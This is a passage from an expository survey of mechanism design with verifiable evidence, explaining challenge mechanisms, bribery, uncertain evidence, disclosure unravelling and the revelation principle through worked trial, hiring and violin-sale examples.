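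The trial shows how two rounds can be enough. Suppose the judge asks both parties how bad the injury is, makes the award that fits the defendant's report, and fines him 12 if the plaintiff's report differs from his. The plaintiff's report doesn't change the award or anything she pays, so even the slightest dislike of lying makes honesty her best choice. The defendant can work this out and expects her to tell the truth. If the injury is severe, he pays 15 by agreeing with her and 5 + 12 = 17 by claiming it is mild. If it is mild, he pays 5 by agreeing and 15 + 12 = 27 by claiming it is severe.

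These rules work because the judge can punish the defendant without affecting the plaintiff. If the plaintiff dislikes lying less than she would enjoy seeing him fined, she may report whatever she thinks he won't report.

### Why education doesn't prove ability

In Kartik and Tercieux's other case, an employer wants to hire the most able worker and pay a wage equal to what that worker produces. Workers can get an education, which is useless in itself but costs less for more able workers. The cheapest choice for every worker is no education, so no one may study in equilibrium.

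Suppose Dina is the most able of three candidates. Her work is worth either $30,000 or $40,000 to the employer, and all three candidates know which. A year of study would cost her $8,000 if her work is worth $30,000 and $6,000 if it is worth $40,000.

If they all claim that Dina is worth 30 thousand when she is really worth 40 thousand, she can object by offering to study for a year in return for a wage of 37 thousand. That would leave her with 31 thousand. If she were really worth 30 thousand, it would leave her with 29 thousand, less than the 30 thousand she would get without studying, so the employer can believe her.

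If they all claim that Dina is worth 40 when she is worth 30, nobody can object convincingly. Any offer involving study that she would prefer to a wage of 40 when she is worth 30 would be even better for her if she were worth 40. The other candidates want the job just as much in either case. So any mechanism that gives her the right wage when she is worth 40 also has an equilibrium that gives her that wage when she is worth 30.

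Honesty differs from study because the easiest report to make changes with the state. Dina's easiest choice is always to do nothing, and being less able than she claims only makes studying harder.

The same reasoning applies to evidence that no one can forge. When the fruit pickers could show their baskets for free, Ada couldn't prove she had filled seven if she had filled only six. Suppose it now costs her a cent to carry each basket to the farmer. She may no longer carry any in equilibrium, so a missing seventh basket doesn't reveal that she filled only six. The other pickers have no evidence about her work. If the farmer wants to pay Ada differently for six baskets and for seven, the one-cent cost is enough to make that goal unachievable under Kartik and Tercieux's definition.

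### Two ways to make use of costly evidence

One solution is to let people spend money on evidence. The employer could offer Dina 30 thousand dollars without study or 40 thousand with a year and a half of study. If she is worth 40, studying costs her 9 thousand and leaves her with 31, so she studies. If she is worth 30, it costs 12 thousand and leaves her with 28, so she doesn't. She gets the right wage either way, but she wastes 9 thousand dollars on study if she is worth 40. Kartik and Tercieux mention this kind of screening and leave open what planners could achieve in general if they allowed it.

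Banerjee and colleagues partly answer this question by studying a planner who knows only an upper limit on what it costs agents to present their evidence. Their direct mechanism, in which each agent sends a claim and one item of evidence, still implements every measurable goal if the evidence is normal and the planner adjusts the sizes of the payments. Under this mechanism, the pickers would carry all their baskets to the farmer every time, at their own expense.

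The proof is harder than before because an agent may be unwilling to pay to refute a lie that others tell only occasionally. The payments first make lies rare. Since the others are now probably telling the truth, each agent presents all his evidence to support their claims. Once all the evidence is presented, agents no longer gain by lying even occasionally.

This result doesn't cover forgery. If anyone can fake a scan for some finite sum, the same items are available in every state, and only a goal that never changes is measurable. Banerjee and colleagues' other result applies here, provided that the planner knows how the costs vary with the state. It requires a version of evidence-monotonicity for fixed preferences, works with two or more agents, and has them present only their cheapest evidence in equilibrium. (It covers only equilibria in which nobody chooses at random.)

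In this second mechanism, an agent challenges a claim by naming a price for presenting different evidence. Suppose a genuine scan is free and a forged one costs $3,000. If everyone claims that a severe injury is mild, the defendant can offer to show the scan for $1,000. He would lose money on this offer if he had to forge the scan. If everyone claims that a mild injury is severe, he can offer to pay $1,000 to be excused from showing a scan. He would lose money on this offer if he had a genuine scan.

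The other solution is to ask for costly evidence only after a challenge. Suppose Dina states what she is worth, and another candidate may challenge her. If challenged, she pays a fine larger than anything at stake, but gets 7 thousand dollars back if she studies for a year. Studying costs her 6 if she is worth 40 and 8 if she is worth 30, so she studies only if she is worth 40. The refund has to lie between the two costs, like the reward for a scan. If the challenger's payments are also set as in the scan case, Dina tells the truth and nobody studies.

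This is consistent with Kartik and Tercieux's negative result, because that result concerns Nash equilibrium, and the challenge relies on subgame perfection to rule out bluffs. The employer would also have to wait a year for the result of a challenge.

### Buying silence

In Ben-Porath and Lipman's model, the agents cannot pay each other on the side. We can use the model's payoffs to calculate what would happen if the agents could, although this calculation isn't one of Ben-Porath and Lipman's results. Suppose genuine scans are free again, the injury is severe, and the defendant admits it. The plaintiff challenges him anyway.

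| After the false challenge | Defendant | Plaintiff | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| He shows the scan | −12 | −12 | −24 |
| He stays silent | −13 | +12 | −1 |
| He stays silent for a bribe of 2 | −11 | +10 | −1 |

Without a bribe, he shows the scan and she regrets the challenge. If he accepts a bribe of 2 to withhold it, both are better off than if he had shown it, and she gains 10 by challenging an honest man.

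If the defendant expects this, he won't be honest. Admitting to a severe injury costs him 15 + 11 = 26. If he claims it is mild, she challenges him, he shows the scan, and he loses only 5 + 12 = 17. The judge then makes the smaller award for a severe injury.

The bribe has to be more than 1 to persuade the defendant to stay silent and less than 12 to leave the plaintiff with a profit. His silence saves the two of them 23 in total. If they split this saving equally, she pays him 12.5 and loses 0.5 overall, so she wouldn't have challenged him in the first place. The false challenge is profitable only if she can negotiate a smaller bribe, for instance by making a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

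They also need a way to enforce the deal. If she pays first, he can keep the money and still show the scan to save 1. If he stays silent first, she can refuse to pay. They would need to trust each other, expect to deal with each other again, or have a third party hold the money.

A third agent who receives the fines would get 24 if the defendant showed the scan and only 1 otherwise, so he would have a reason to pay the defendant up to 23 to show it.

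The judge can prevent this bribe by making the reward larger than the fine. With a reward of 13, silence costs the defendant 25 instead of 12. The plaintiff would have to pay him more than 13 to keep quiet, but she wins only 12.

### Buying a forgery

But a larger reward makes forgery more tempting, and a bribe can pay for a forgery too. Suppose the reward is 1 again and forging a scan costs 3. The injury is mild, the defendant says so, and the plaintiff challenges him. He wouldn't forge a scan on his own, since he would spend 3 to save 1. But if the plaintiff pays him 4 to forge one, he loses 12 + 3 − 4 = 11 instead of 13. The forged scan contradicts his claim, so she wins 12 and keeps 8 after paying the bribe.

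To prevent this, forging would have to cost more than 13. The defendant needs at least *δ* − *ε* to forge a scan and at least *ε* − *κ* to withhold a genuine one. If the plaintiff can dictate the terms, the judge is safe from both bribes only if each of these amounts is larger than the fine *F*. The condition for the mechanism to work becomes

*κ* + *F* < *ε* < *δ* − *F*.

The judge can find such a reward only if forging costs over 2*F* more than genuine proof. Here that means more than 24 thousand dollars, although the two awards differ by only 10 thousand. Ben-Porath and Lipman's result that any forging cost is enough therefore depends on agents being unable to pay each other.

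### Deals that leave both sides better off

Banerjee and colleagues raise a similar problem with contracts. Many two-party mechanisms fine both parties in some situations, as the judge does after a false challenge, which gives the parties a reason to renegotiate and avoid the fines.

In an example from Maskin and Moore, a seller can spend money to make a product more valuable to a buyer. Both can see whether she has done so, but a court can't. If the improvement costs more than half the value it adds, no contract survives renegotiation, because the buyer can refuse the product and then renegotiate the price.

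Evidence can help here, for example if the seller can prove that she made the improvement. Banerjee and colleagues give a condition on the evidence that is necessary and sufficient for two parties to be able to write a contract they won't want to renegotiate. Such a contract must never lead to an outcome that both parties would give up for another, so any fine on one party has to go to the other. Ben-Porath and Lipman's mechanism for two agents doesn't meet this requirement, since both agents pay after an unjustified challenge.

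Even fines that one party pays the other can't stop two people who gain from the same lie and can make a binding agreement in advance. Suppose an insurer pays the damages, and the plaintiff and defendant agree to call a mild injury severe and share the extra $10,000. The plaintiff could gain $12,000 by challenging the lie, but the defendant would lose $13,000, so together they do better if she accepts it. A larger fine makes no difference, because it raises her gain and his loss by the same amount.

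## What if agents are unsure what others want or can prove?

Complete information means that the agents know what the others want, what the others can prove and what the facts are. Agents can lack any one of these kinds of knowledge and still have the other two. Two litigants may both know how bad an injury is, although neither knows how much the other cares about the money or which documents the other has kept. Ben-Porath and Lipman's mechanisms still work if agents don't know each other's preferences. But some goals can't be implemented if agents don't know what evidence the others have, and even slight doubt about the facts can stop the challenge mechanism from working.

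### Not knowing what others want

Ben-Porath and Lipman model ignorance about preferences by giving each agent a private type, which determines what he wants and what he believes about the other agents' types. The state still includes everyone's evidence and everything that matters to the planner, and it remains common knowledge among the agents. Types may be related to the state or to each other in any way. The agents needn't agree on how likely each type is, only on which combinations are possible.

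Theorem 4 extends the mechanism with tiny payments to this setting. Under the same conditions as in Theorem 2, the mechanism implements the goal in Bayesian Nash equilibrium, where every type of every agent does the best he can given his beliefs about the others. Theorem 5 extends the challenge mechanism too, provided the fine is larger than any possible type's stake in the outcome. It uses perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which adapts subgame perfection to agents with private information.

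The rules of both mechanisms stay the same. In the scan case, suppose the plaintiff doesn't know whether the defendant wants to save money or hopes she gets the larger award. If she challenges him, showing the scan saves him $1,000 either way, so she can still predict what he will do. In the water company's case, Nora may not know what Omar wants, so she may not know what message he will send. The proof of Theorem 2 already covers the case where Omar chooses his message at random, which would leave her with the same uncertainty.

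Uncertainty about preferences is a bigger problem for a mechanism that relies on them than for one that relies on evidence. When Bob challenges Alice's claim about the state, she reveals the truth by choosing between oil and coal. If some people in Alice's position prefer coal in both states, and Bob can't tell whether she is one of them, her choice of coal no longer proves which state is true. By contrast, whether a defendant can show a scan depends on whether the scan exists, not on his tastes.

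Theorems 4 and 5 still don't cover types who care about other agents' transfers, such as a plaintiff who enjoys seeing the defendant fined.

### Not knowing what others can prove

The challenge mechanism depends much more on agents knowing each other's evidence. Suppose hospitals lose so many scans that the defendant has one in only 30 per cent of severe cases. He knows whether he has it, but the plaintiff doesn't. If he falsely claims that a severe injury is mild and she challenges him, she gains 12 with probability 0.3 and loses 12 with probability 0.7. She expects to lose 4.8 by challenging, so she doesn't challenge him.

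The judge could adjust the payments to these odds. In other cases no rules would help, and *Implementation with Uncertain Evidence* (Banerjee and Chen, 2022) identifies these cases. In its main model, the agents know the state but receive their evidence at random.

| | The true state | How likely each agent is to have each item in each state | What agent *i* actually has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Doesn't know | Knows | Doesn't know |
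| Agent *i* | Knows | Knows | Knows |
| Other agents | Know | Know | Don't know |

The planner also knows an upper limit on the stakes, but not what the agents want. Each agent can present all his evidence or any part of it. Once an agent knows the state, he can learn nothing more about the others' evidence from his own. For example, two laboratories are both likely to have a vaccine candidate if the disease is an easy target, but given how hard the target is, one laboratory's success doesn't make the other's more or less likely. The desired outcome depends only on the state, not on which evidence the agents have.

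### A lie that no evidence contradicts

Banerjee and Chen illustrate the problem with a damages trial. The damage is low, medium or high, and the court wants a different award for each. Both parties know the damage. The plaintiff may have a medical report that rules out low damage, and the defendant has no evidence.

| True damage | Chance that the plaintiff has the report |
|---|---|
| Low | 0% |
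| Medium | 60% |
| High | 40% |

(Perhaps the most badly injured people go straight to surgery, where nobody writes such reports.) The chances are different in each of the three states, so we might expect the court to be able to tell the states apart.

Suppose the damage is medium and the plaintiff wants to claim it is high. Nothing she has can disprove her claim, since the report is consistent with high damage. Her only risk is showing the report too often. So when she has it, she shows it with probability 2/3 and otherwise hides it. She has the report with probability 0.6, so the court sees it with probability 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, the same probability as if the damage were high. Banerjee and Chen call this a perfect deception.

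In general, let *p_i(s)* be the probability distribution of agent *i*'s evidence in state *s*. There is a perfect deception from *s* to *s′* if every agent can turn *p_i(s)* into *p_i(s′)* by withholding evidence, at random if necessary. The false state *s′* is nonrefutable at *s* if no agent can have any evidence in *s* that he couldn't also have in *s′*. A social choice function *f* then satisfies No Perfect Deceptions if:

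If the agents can perfectly imitate state *s′* when the true state is *s*, and no evidence available in *s* could refute *s′*, then *f(s)* = *f(s′)*.

A planner can implement *f* in Bayesian Nash equilibrium with a finite mechanism, whatever the agents' preferences within the known limit, if and only if *f* satisfies this condition (Theorem 1). The result applies to two or more agents and covers equilibria in which they choose at random.

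The court cannot achieve its goal because a plaintiff with medium damage can pass as one with high damage. The reverse deception is impossible, since a plaintiff with high damage would have to show a report 60 per cent of the time and has one only 40 per cent of the time, but a deception in one direction is enough to defeat the goal. The court can still separate low damage from the other two, because a plaintiff with low damage never has a report to show.

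If evidence is certain, a lie can be both nonrefutable and a perfect deception only if everyone has the same evidence in both states. The condition then reduces to measurability.

### Why better rules wouldn't help the court

Banerjee and Chen prove that the condition is necessary by copying an equilibrium from one state into another. Suppose some rules implement the court's goal, and consider any equilibrium under those rules when damage is high. Now suppose damage is medium, but the defendant behaves as he would if it were high. A plaintiff without a report behaves like a high-damage plaintiff without a report. A plaintiff with a report behaves like a high-damage plaintiff with a report two-thirds of the time, and like a high-damage plaintiff without one the rest of the time.

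The defendant can't gain by doing anything else. He has the same options and preferences as in the high-damage case and faces the same mix of behaviour from the plaintiff, and switching to another option wouldn't have helped him there.

The plaintiff is willing to randomize because, in the high-damage equilibrium, every message that a plaintiff might send leads to the high award and no transfers. She also can't gain by sending any other message. Whatever evidence she has, some plaintiff with high damage has at least as much, could send the same messages, and has no profitable alternative. (This step would fail if she could have evidence under medium damage that isn't available under high damage, because she might earn a reward by showing it.) The copied behaviour is therefore an equilibrium, and it gives the high award for medium damage.

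The argument relies on the parties' preferences not changing with the damage. The condition is necessary because Banerjee and Chen require the rules to work for all preferences, including fixed ones. A planner who knew how preferences varied with the state might achieve more.

### When the frequencies give a lie away

Withholding evidence can only make it look scarcer than it is. Banerjee and Chen use this to give a simple test for imitation. A set of possible collections of evidence is upward closed if adding items to any collection in it gives another collection in it. Agent *i* can imitate *s′* in *s* exactly when every upward-closed set is at least as likely under *p_i(s)* as under *p_i(s′)*.

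Swapping the 60 and 40 per cent in the trial wouldn't help the court, because a plaintiff with high damage could then hide the report a third of the times they had it and pass for one with medium damage. When the only evidence is a single report that can turn up in both states, an agent in one of the states can always pass for an agent in the other.

A rare item of evidence can solve the problem. Suppose that 1 per cent of plaintiffs with high damage also have a scan that proves it. A plaintiff with medium damage never has such a scan, so she can't imitate this. The scan therefore separates the two states, even though she has no evidence that refutes high damage.

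A second source of evidence can also help if its frequencies differ in the opposite direction. Suppose the defendant may have a video of the accident that is consistent with both medium and high damage. He has it 30 per cent of the time if the damage is medium and 50 per cent of the time if it is high. If both parties claim high damage when it is medium, he now has to show the video more often than he has it. If they claim medium damage when it is high, the plaintiff has to show her report more often than she has it.

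But a court that hears a case once can't observe frequencies. It sees either a video or no video, and both are possible whatever the damage. Banerjee and Chen solve this by letting someone who knows the truth bet on what evidence will turn up. They compare this to betting on a card drawn from a deck that you know is missing a black card. A bet that wins 99 cents on red and loses a dollar on black loses money on average with a full deck but makes money with this one.

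In the trial, the plaintiff could challenge a joint claim of high damage by betting on the defendant's video. Suppose she receives 40 dollars if he shows no video and pays 60 if he shows one. If the damage is high and he shows any video he has, she loses 10 dollars on average. If it is medium, she gains 10 dollars on average, and more if he sometimes hides the video. The bet doesn't change the award, so when the damage is medium she takes it even if she wants the lie to succeed.

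### Turning small payments into honest claims

The bet alone doesn't correct the award, so Banerjee and Chen combine it with two other devices. They seat the agents in a circle, and each agent makes two claims about the state. The first describes his own evidence, and the second predicts the evidence of the agent to his right. The planner bases the outcome on the first claims.

The planner scores each prediction against the evidence the neighbour presents. If *q* is the predicted distribution and *E* is the evidence, the score is 2*q(E)* minus the sum of the squared probabilities in *q*. An example is the trial without the video, in a case where the damage is medium and the plaintiff shows the report whenever she has it.

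| Defendant's prediction | Score if she shows the report | Score if she doesn't | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium (60% chance of a report) | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| High (40% chance of a report) | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.44 |

The true prediction earns the defendant a higher score on average, so he makes it. The plaintiff pays a fine slightly larger than the stakes if her claim implies a different distribution from his prediction, so she tells the truth too. The planner pays the defendant only the difference between his score and the score the plaintiff's claim would have earned. When his prediction matches her claim, this difference is zero whether or not a report turns up, so nobody pays anything in equilibrium.

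All this requires the plaintiff to show everything she has. The planner therefore makes small payments for evidence whenever the claims conflict, someone's evidence refutes them or someone places a bet. If everyone agrees on a lie that evidence can't refute, only a bet can start the payments. The payments lead the agents to show all their evidence. The scores then make the predictions accurate, and the fine brings the claims into line with the predictions.

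The remaining device deals with lies that evidence could refute but rarely does. Suppose only one plaintiff in ten with medium damage has the report, and both parties claim that the damage is low. If the stakes are 10 thousand dollars, a fine that applies only when the report turns up might have to be 100 thousand or more to deter the lie. Banerjee and Chen avoid this by also asking the defendant how likely the plaintiff is to refute the claim. The planner pays the plaintiff a little for a report that refutes it, so she shows the report if she has it, and the defendant loses least by answering 10 per cent. If the defendant gives any answer above zero, the planner pays the plaintiff for whatever evidence she shows, even when it refutes nothing. She then always shows everything she has, and the predictions and claims become accurate as before.

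With these devices, the largest payment anyone could face is barely more than the stakes, whereas the direct mechanism for cases where evidence is certain needs fines several times larger. But the resulting mechanism requires agents to fill in a form that hardly anyone would want to complete. Banerjee and Chen use it to show which goals are achievable in principle without integer games, not as a proposal for a practical procedure.

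### When nobody knows the whole state

If each agent knows only part of the state, he may be able to lie about his part without contradicting anybody. The planner's goal must then at least be incentive compatible, meaning that honesty is an equilibrium when she asks everyone what they know.

In *Bayesian implementation with verifiable information*, Peralta (2019) studied direct mechanisms in which agents report what they know and present evidence for it. He showed that a planner can fully implement a goal with such a mechanism if and only if the goal is incentive compatible and satisfies a condition he calls evidence distinguishability.

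He also found that these mechanisms gain less from evidence than one might hope. Suppose a goal satisfies his condition and would be incentive compatible even if the planner didn't ask for evidence. Then it also satisfies Bayesian monotonicity, the counterpart of Maskin's condition for agents with private information, for every joint lie that the agents could support with evidence and that would lead to a wrong outcome. The agents' preferences must therefore already give them a way to object to those lies. Peralta concludes that planners need indirect mechanisms, which ask for more than information and evidence, to get the full benefit of evidence for such goals.

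His mechanisms have no transfers, and he considers only agents who don't randomize their lies. Banerjee and Chen point out that direct mechanisms need a stronger condition if agents can also randomize over what to withhold, as the plaintiff with the report does.

Banerjee and Chen allow transfers and indirect mechanisms but restrict what agents can know privately. In one version, everything an agent knows about the state follows from what the others know together. Suppose three inspectors each see a different pair of a factory's three machines. No inspector knows the condition of all three machines, but any two together can work out what the third saw. With only two agents, this requirement makes the state common knowledge again, because each agent's information must determine the other's.

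When agents are unsure of the state, a joint lie is a perfect deception only if every agent faces the same mix of reports and evidence as he would if the lie were true, and no evidence can expose the lie. Both conditions must hold in the true state, in every state that some agent considers possible, in every state that others might then consider possible, and so on. By Theorem 2, a planner can exactly implement a goal if and only if no perfect deception changes the desired outcome.

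The theorem also covers large groups in which the others' information predicts each agent's information almost perfectly. The same condition guarantees the right outcome in every equilibrium once the group is large enough. Agents may make or receive payments in equilibrium, but the expected amounts shrink towards zero as the group grows and the predictions improve. Neither version covers a fact that only one agent knows and nobody else can predict.

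### Can evidence create common knowledge?

In *Provability*, a working paper that hasn't been peer reviewed, Peralta and Tohmé (2020) derive that an event is common knowledge if and only if it follows from an event that every agent could prove. They start from the observation that an agent can prove an event only if he knows it whenever it is true. For example, if an item of evidence proves "the damage is at least medium", the agent has that item in every state where this is true, so he knows the event in all of those states.

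Here, an agent "could prove" an event if evidence for it would be consistent with what he knows, whether or not he has any. The result therefore describes the information agents need for common knowledge, but doesn't show that giving them documents creates it.

They also find that an agent can have separate proof of every event he knows only if he knows the exact state or knows nothing. Suppose a nurse can recognize high damage but can't tell low from medium. When the damage is high, she knows that it is at least medium. If she had an item that proved exactly this, she would also have it when the damage was medium, and could then prove something she didn't know. This limit matters little to a planner here, because the nurse may be able to prove the stronger claim that the damage is high.

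Showing evidence in public is a more direct way to create common knowledge. Once the defendant puts the scan on the table, both parties know that the injury is severe, and each knows that the other knows. But this comes too late to replace the assumption in the challenge mechanism. The plaintiff has to decide whether to challenge before she sees the scan, and in equilibrium she never sees it. (Peralta and Tohmé don't discuss mechanisms of this kind.)

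### A slight doubt about the facts

Without evidence, mechanisms that rely on subgame perfection can fail when agents are only nearly sure of the state. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, show this with a buyer and a seller. The buyer values a good at 14 if its quality is high and at 10 if it is low, and he should pay that value. He announces the quality and pays the matching price, unless he says "low" and the seller challenges him.

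If the seller challenges the buyer's claim, he pays a fine of 9 and chooses between buying the good for 6 and taking a 50 per cent chance of getting it free. A high-quality good is worth 14 to him, so he buys it, because 14 − 6 = 8 is more than 7. A low-quality good is worth 10, so he takes the chance, because 10 − 6 = 4 is less than 5. The seller gains 9 if he buys and loses 9 if he doesn't. When both know the quality, she challenges only false claims, so the buyer tells the truth.

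Now suppose the buyer and seller each receive a private signal of the quality. Both signals are almost always right, but the buyer's is much more reliable. If the buyer always told the truth, a seller with a high signal who heard "low" would conclude that her own signal was wrong. If her signal is wrong about 1 per cent of the time and both qualities are equally likely beforehand, she would be 99.5 per cent sure that the quality was low. She wouldn't challenge him, so a buyer with a high signal would say "low" and save 4. Always telling the truth is therefore not an equilibrium.

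Aghion and colleagues also prove a general result about goals that aren't Maskin-monotonic. If a mechanism with finitely many strategies implements such a goal in subgame-perfect equilibrium, some arbitrarily small doubts about the state will give it an equilibrium with a wrong outcome. Threats that were bluffs under complete information can become credible when agents have doubts. *Robustness of Subgame Perfect Implementation* (2016), a Bank of England staff working paper, responds that people typically know their own preferences better than others do, and considers only doubts that fit this pattern.

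Neither the general result nor Theorem 5 settles whether Ben-Porath and Lipman's challenge mechanism has the same weakness. The general result concerns mechanisms in which agents can only talk. Theorem 5 keeps the state commonly known, and Ben-Porath and Lipman leave other kinds of incomplete information to future work. We can check for this weakness by adding a small doubt to the scan case, a calculation that none of these papers includes.

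Suppose mild and severe injuries are equally likely, and the defendant has a scan exactly when the injury is severe. He knows from his files which it is. The plaintiff relies on a doctor who is right 99 per cent of the time. If the defendant always told the truth, she would believe him over her doctor and never challenge a claim of "mild". But he would then claim "mild" when the injury was severe and pay 5 instead of 15. So the challenge mechanism has the same problem, even though the evidence is perfect.

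The damage may be small. In one equilibrium, the defendant lies in about 1 per cent of severe cases. At that rate, when he claims "mild" and the plaintiff's doctor says "severe", she is equally likely to win or lose 12 by challenging. She challenges about 84 per cent of the time in such cases, so she catches five out of six lies. Lying therefore costs him 5 + 12 × 5/6 = 15 on average, the same as telling the truth. He lies less often if the doctor is more accurate.

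But there is also a bad equilibrium, in which the defendant always claims "mild". If he ever claimed "severe", the plaintiff would decide that her doctor was wrong and challenge him, expecting him to have no scan. Telling the truth about a severe injury would cost him 15 + 12 = 27. Claiming "mild" costs him just under 17, even though she almost always challenges that too. The judge therefore makes the smaller award in every severe case. The plaintiff's belief is strange, because when the injury is mild, the defendant can only lose by claiming that it is severe. But perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows this belief because it puts no limits on what she believes after a claim she never expected to hear. If she knew the injury for certain, she couldn't hold this belief.

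Mechanisms in which everyone moves at once are safer in this respect. In a game with finitely many messages, as doubts about the state shrink to nothing, any limit of equilibria is an equilibrium of the game without doubts. Banerjee and colleagues' direct mechanism has finitely many messages, and all its equilibria without doubts, including mixed ones, give the right outcome. With small enough doubts, every equilibrium should therefore give the right outcome with high probability. This is an inference from the general behaviour of finite games, not a published theorem about evidence. If the judge suspects that the parties are not quite certain of the facts, she has a reason to accept the direct mechanism's larger fines.

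## What if there is only one informed agent, or the planner cannot commit?

The mechanisms so far rely on one informed agent to expose another's lies, and they assume that the planner will follow her own rules. Suppose instead that the plaintiff in the scan case is a baby. Only the defendant knows whether the injury is severe, and only he has the scan that would prove it.

### Nobody to challenge the defendant

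Ben-Porath and Lipman show that the judge can no longer achieve her goal. If some set of rules did achieve it, a defendant in a mild case would be able to pay 5 thousand dollars without showing a scan, since he has none. A defendant in a severe case could then hide his scan, behave the same way, and pay 5 thousand dollars instead of 15 thousand.

As before, a fine for showing nothing would also penalize defendants who have no scan. The judge could instead get defendants to show the scan by refunding them more than 10 thousand dollars. The baby would then get 15 thousand dollars in severe cases, but the public would pay for the refund every time, and the defendant would pay less for a severe injury than for a mild one.

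The earlier examples had an honest equilibrium alongside bad ones, but here there is no honest equilibrium. A single agent who faces fixed rules has nobody to coordinate with, so an equilibrium is any choice that is best for him. Partial and full implementation therefore differ only when he is indifferent between two choices.

The result depends on what the agent wants. If a pianist wants a job that the planner reserves for pianists, the planner can hire her when she plays a piece.

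### When silence is bad news

In papers published in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed how much a single agent may reveal when he wants to look good. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, describe these papers as the first on games with evidence.

Suppose a seller has a violin whose quality is a whole number from 1 to 10, with each number equally likely. He knows the quality and has a certificate that proves it, which he can show or hide. Buyers compete with one another, so the price equals the average quality they expect. Nobody has committed to any rules.

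If buyers expected every seller to hide his certificate, they would pay 5.5 for a violin without one. Sellers of violins worth more than that would then show their certificates, so buyers would lower their estimate of the rest.

| Qualities that buyers expect without a certificate | Price without a certificate | Sellers who would rather show theirs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 6 to 10 |
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
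| 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

Economists call this unravelling. If sellers of several different qualities stayed silent, the best of them would have above-average quality and would do better to prove it. The price therefore equals the quality in every equilibrium, even though only one agent is informed and the buyers have made no promises.

The judge can't treat silence as a sign of a severe injury, the way buyers hold a seller's silence against him, because a defendant in a mild case has no evidence to show. A seller whom buyers wrongly suspect can clear himself by showing his certificate.

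### When the certificate may be missing

Now suppose that half the sellers of each quality have lost their certificates, and buyers can't tell who has. Ben-Porath and colleagues study this kind of evidence, which Ronald Dye introduced in 1985. Each agent can either prove his type (everything he privately knows) exactly or prove nothing.

When every type wants to look good, the value that others assign to silence is a number *v\** that satisfies

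*v\** = the average value of the types that have no evidence or are worth at most *v\**.

Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that exactly one number does this. In the violin example, there are 20 equally likely cases, one with a certificate and one without for each quality. If sellers with certificates for qualities 1 to 4 hide them, the silent group contains 14 cases with a total quality of 55 + 10 = 65, so *v\** is 65/14, or about 4.64. Sellers who can prove a quality of 5 or more then show their certificates, and those who can prove only 4 or less hide them, which matches the assumption.

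Unravelling therefore stops partway. A seller who has lost the certificate for a violin of quality 10 gets 4.64, and so does a seller hiding proof that his violin is worth 1. If only one certificate in ten were missing, *v\** would fall to about 2.93, and only sellers of qualities 1 and 2 would hide their certificates. All equilibria still give the same prices, but those prices often differ from what the violins are worth.

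### Can a planner just ask for the truth?

Most work on evidence in mechanism design has looked for mechanisms with at least one good equilibrium. When agents have no evidence, the revelation principle simplifies this search. If any mechanism has an equilibrium with the desired outcomes, then a mechanism that asks each agent for his type has an honest equilibrium with the same outcomes. Green and Laffont's *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (1986) showed that the principle can fail when an agent's type limits what he can claim.

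For example, suppose an agency wants to hire translators whose skill is good or excellent, but not basic. Every translator wants the job. In an interview, a translator can pass for someone less skilled or one level better.

| True skill | Skills the translator can claim |
|---|---|
| Basic | Basic, good |
| Good | Basic, good, excellent |
| Excellent | Basic, good, excellent |

If the agency hires everyone who claims to be good, it also hires the basic translators, because they can make the same claim. If it hires only those who claim to be excellent, it gets exactly the people it wants, but the good ones have to exaggerate to get the job. No rule lets the agency hire good translators who report their skill honestly without also hiring basic ones.

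Green and Laffont's nested range condition rules out such cases. It requires that if type A can pass for type B, and B can pass for C, then A can also pass for C. The planner can then always ask for the truth. If B did best by claiming to be C under her original rules, she can change them so that an honest B gets the same outcome. This doesn't give A a new reason to claim to be B, because he could already have claimed to be C under the original rules and chose not to. The translators violate the condition because a basic one can pass for good, and a good one for excellent, but a basic one can't pass for excellent.

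A planner can also restore honesty by treating what an agent says separately from what he shows. *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design* (Bull and Watson, 2007) and *Mechanism design with partial state verifiability* (Deneckere and Severinov, 2008) each establish a version of the revelation principle based on this separation. If agents can present all their evidence together, the planner can ask each of them to state his true type and show everything he has. A good translator would then say that her skill is good and give her best performance, which would pass for excellent. A basic translator could also claim to be good but couldn't match that performance.

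When agents can't present all their evidence together, Deneckere and Severinov show that one round of messages may not be enough. Suppose only a plaintiff knows whether she hurt her back, her knee or both, and the court will look at only one X-ray. The court wants to award $15,000 for both injuries and $10,000 for one. If she chooses which X-ray to show, the court has the same problem as the bridge inquiry, because one X-ray can't prove both injuries.

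The judge can instead hear her claim first. If she claims both injuries, the judge tosses a coin to decide which X-ray to ask for, and awards nothing if she can't produce it. A plaintiff with one injury would average 7.5 by claiming both, so she prefers the certain 10 for claiming only one, unless she enjoys gambling.

This works because the judge can threaten an outcome the plaintiff likes less than the one she would get by telling the truth. If such a punishment exists for every agent, Deneckere and Severinov find that agents can first choose from menus of rules and then show the evidence a mediator requests. Without such a punishment, the planner can sometimes achieve more by letting agents reveal evidence gradually. Deneckere and Severinov regard this result as a foundation for a theory of debate.

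All these results concern partial implementation.

### What if the judge can't keep her word?

The challenge mechanism requires the judge to commit to an award she knows is wrong. If the defendant falsely claims that the injury is mild and then shows the scan, she has to award 5 thousand dollars even though the scan proves that the plaintiff should get 15. If she awarded 15 instead, showing the scan would cost the defendant 10 and save him only 1. He would hide it, and the plaintiff would be afraid to challenge him.

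In this example, a larger reward for proof solves the problem if the law fixes the fines. With a reward of 11 instead of 1, a defendant caught in this lie would pay 15 + 12 = 27 if he showed the scan. If he hid it and the judge concluded that the injury was mild, he would pay 5 + 23 = 28, so he would choose to show it. This calculation covers only one example, and Ben-Porath and Lipman leave the case of planners with less power to commit for future work.

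Ben-Porath and colleagues identify a different class of problems in which commitment gains the planner nothing. Here each agent knows only his own type. The planner doesn't insist on a particular outcome in each state, but has beliefs about how likely each type is and wants the highest payoff on average. Their result relies on four main conditions:

- Each agent's type is independent of the others' types, and he cares only about the outcome and his own type.
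- Each agent can present all his evidence together.
- An agent's types may rank outcomes in the same order or in exactly opposite orders, but all of them are indifferent between the same outcomes.
- The planner's payoff from outcome *a* is *u₀(a)* + Σ *u_i(a)v_i(t_i)*.

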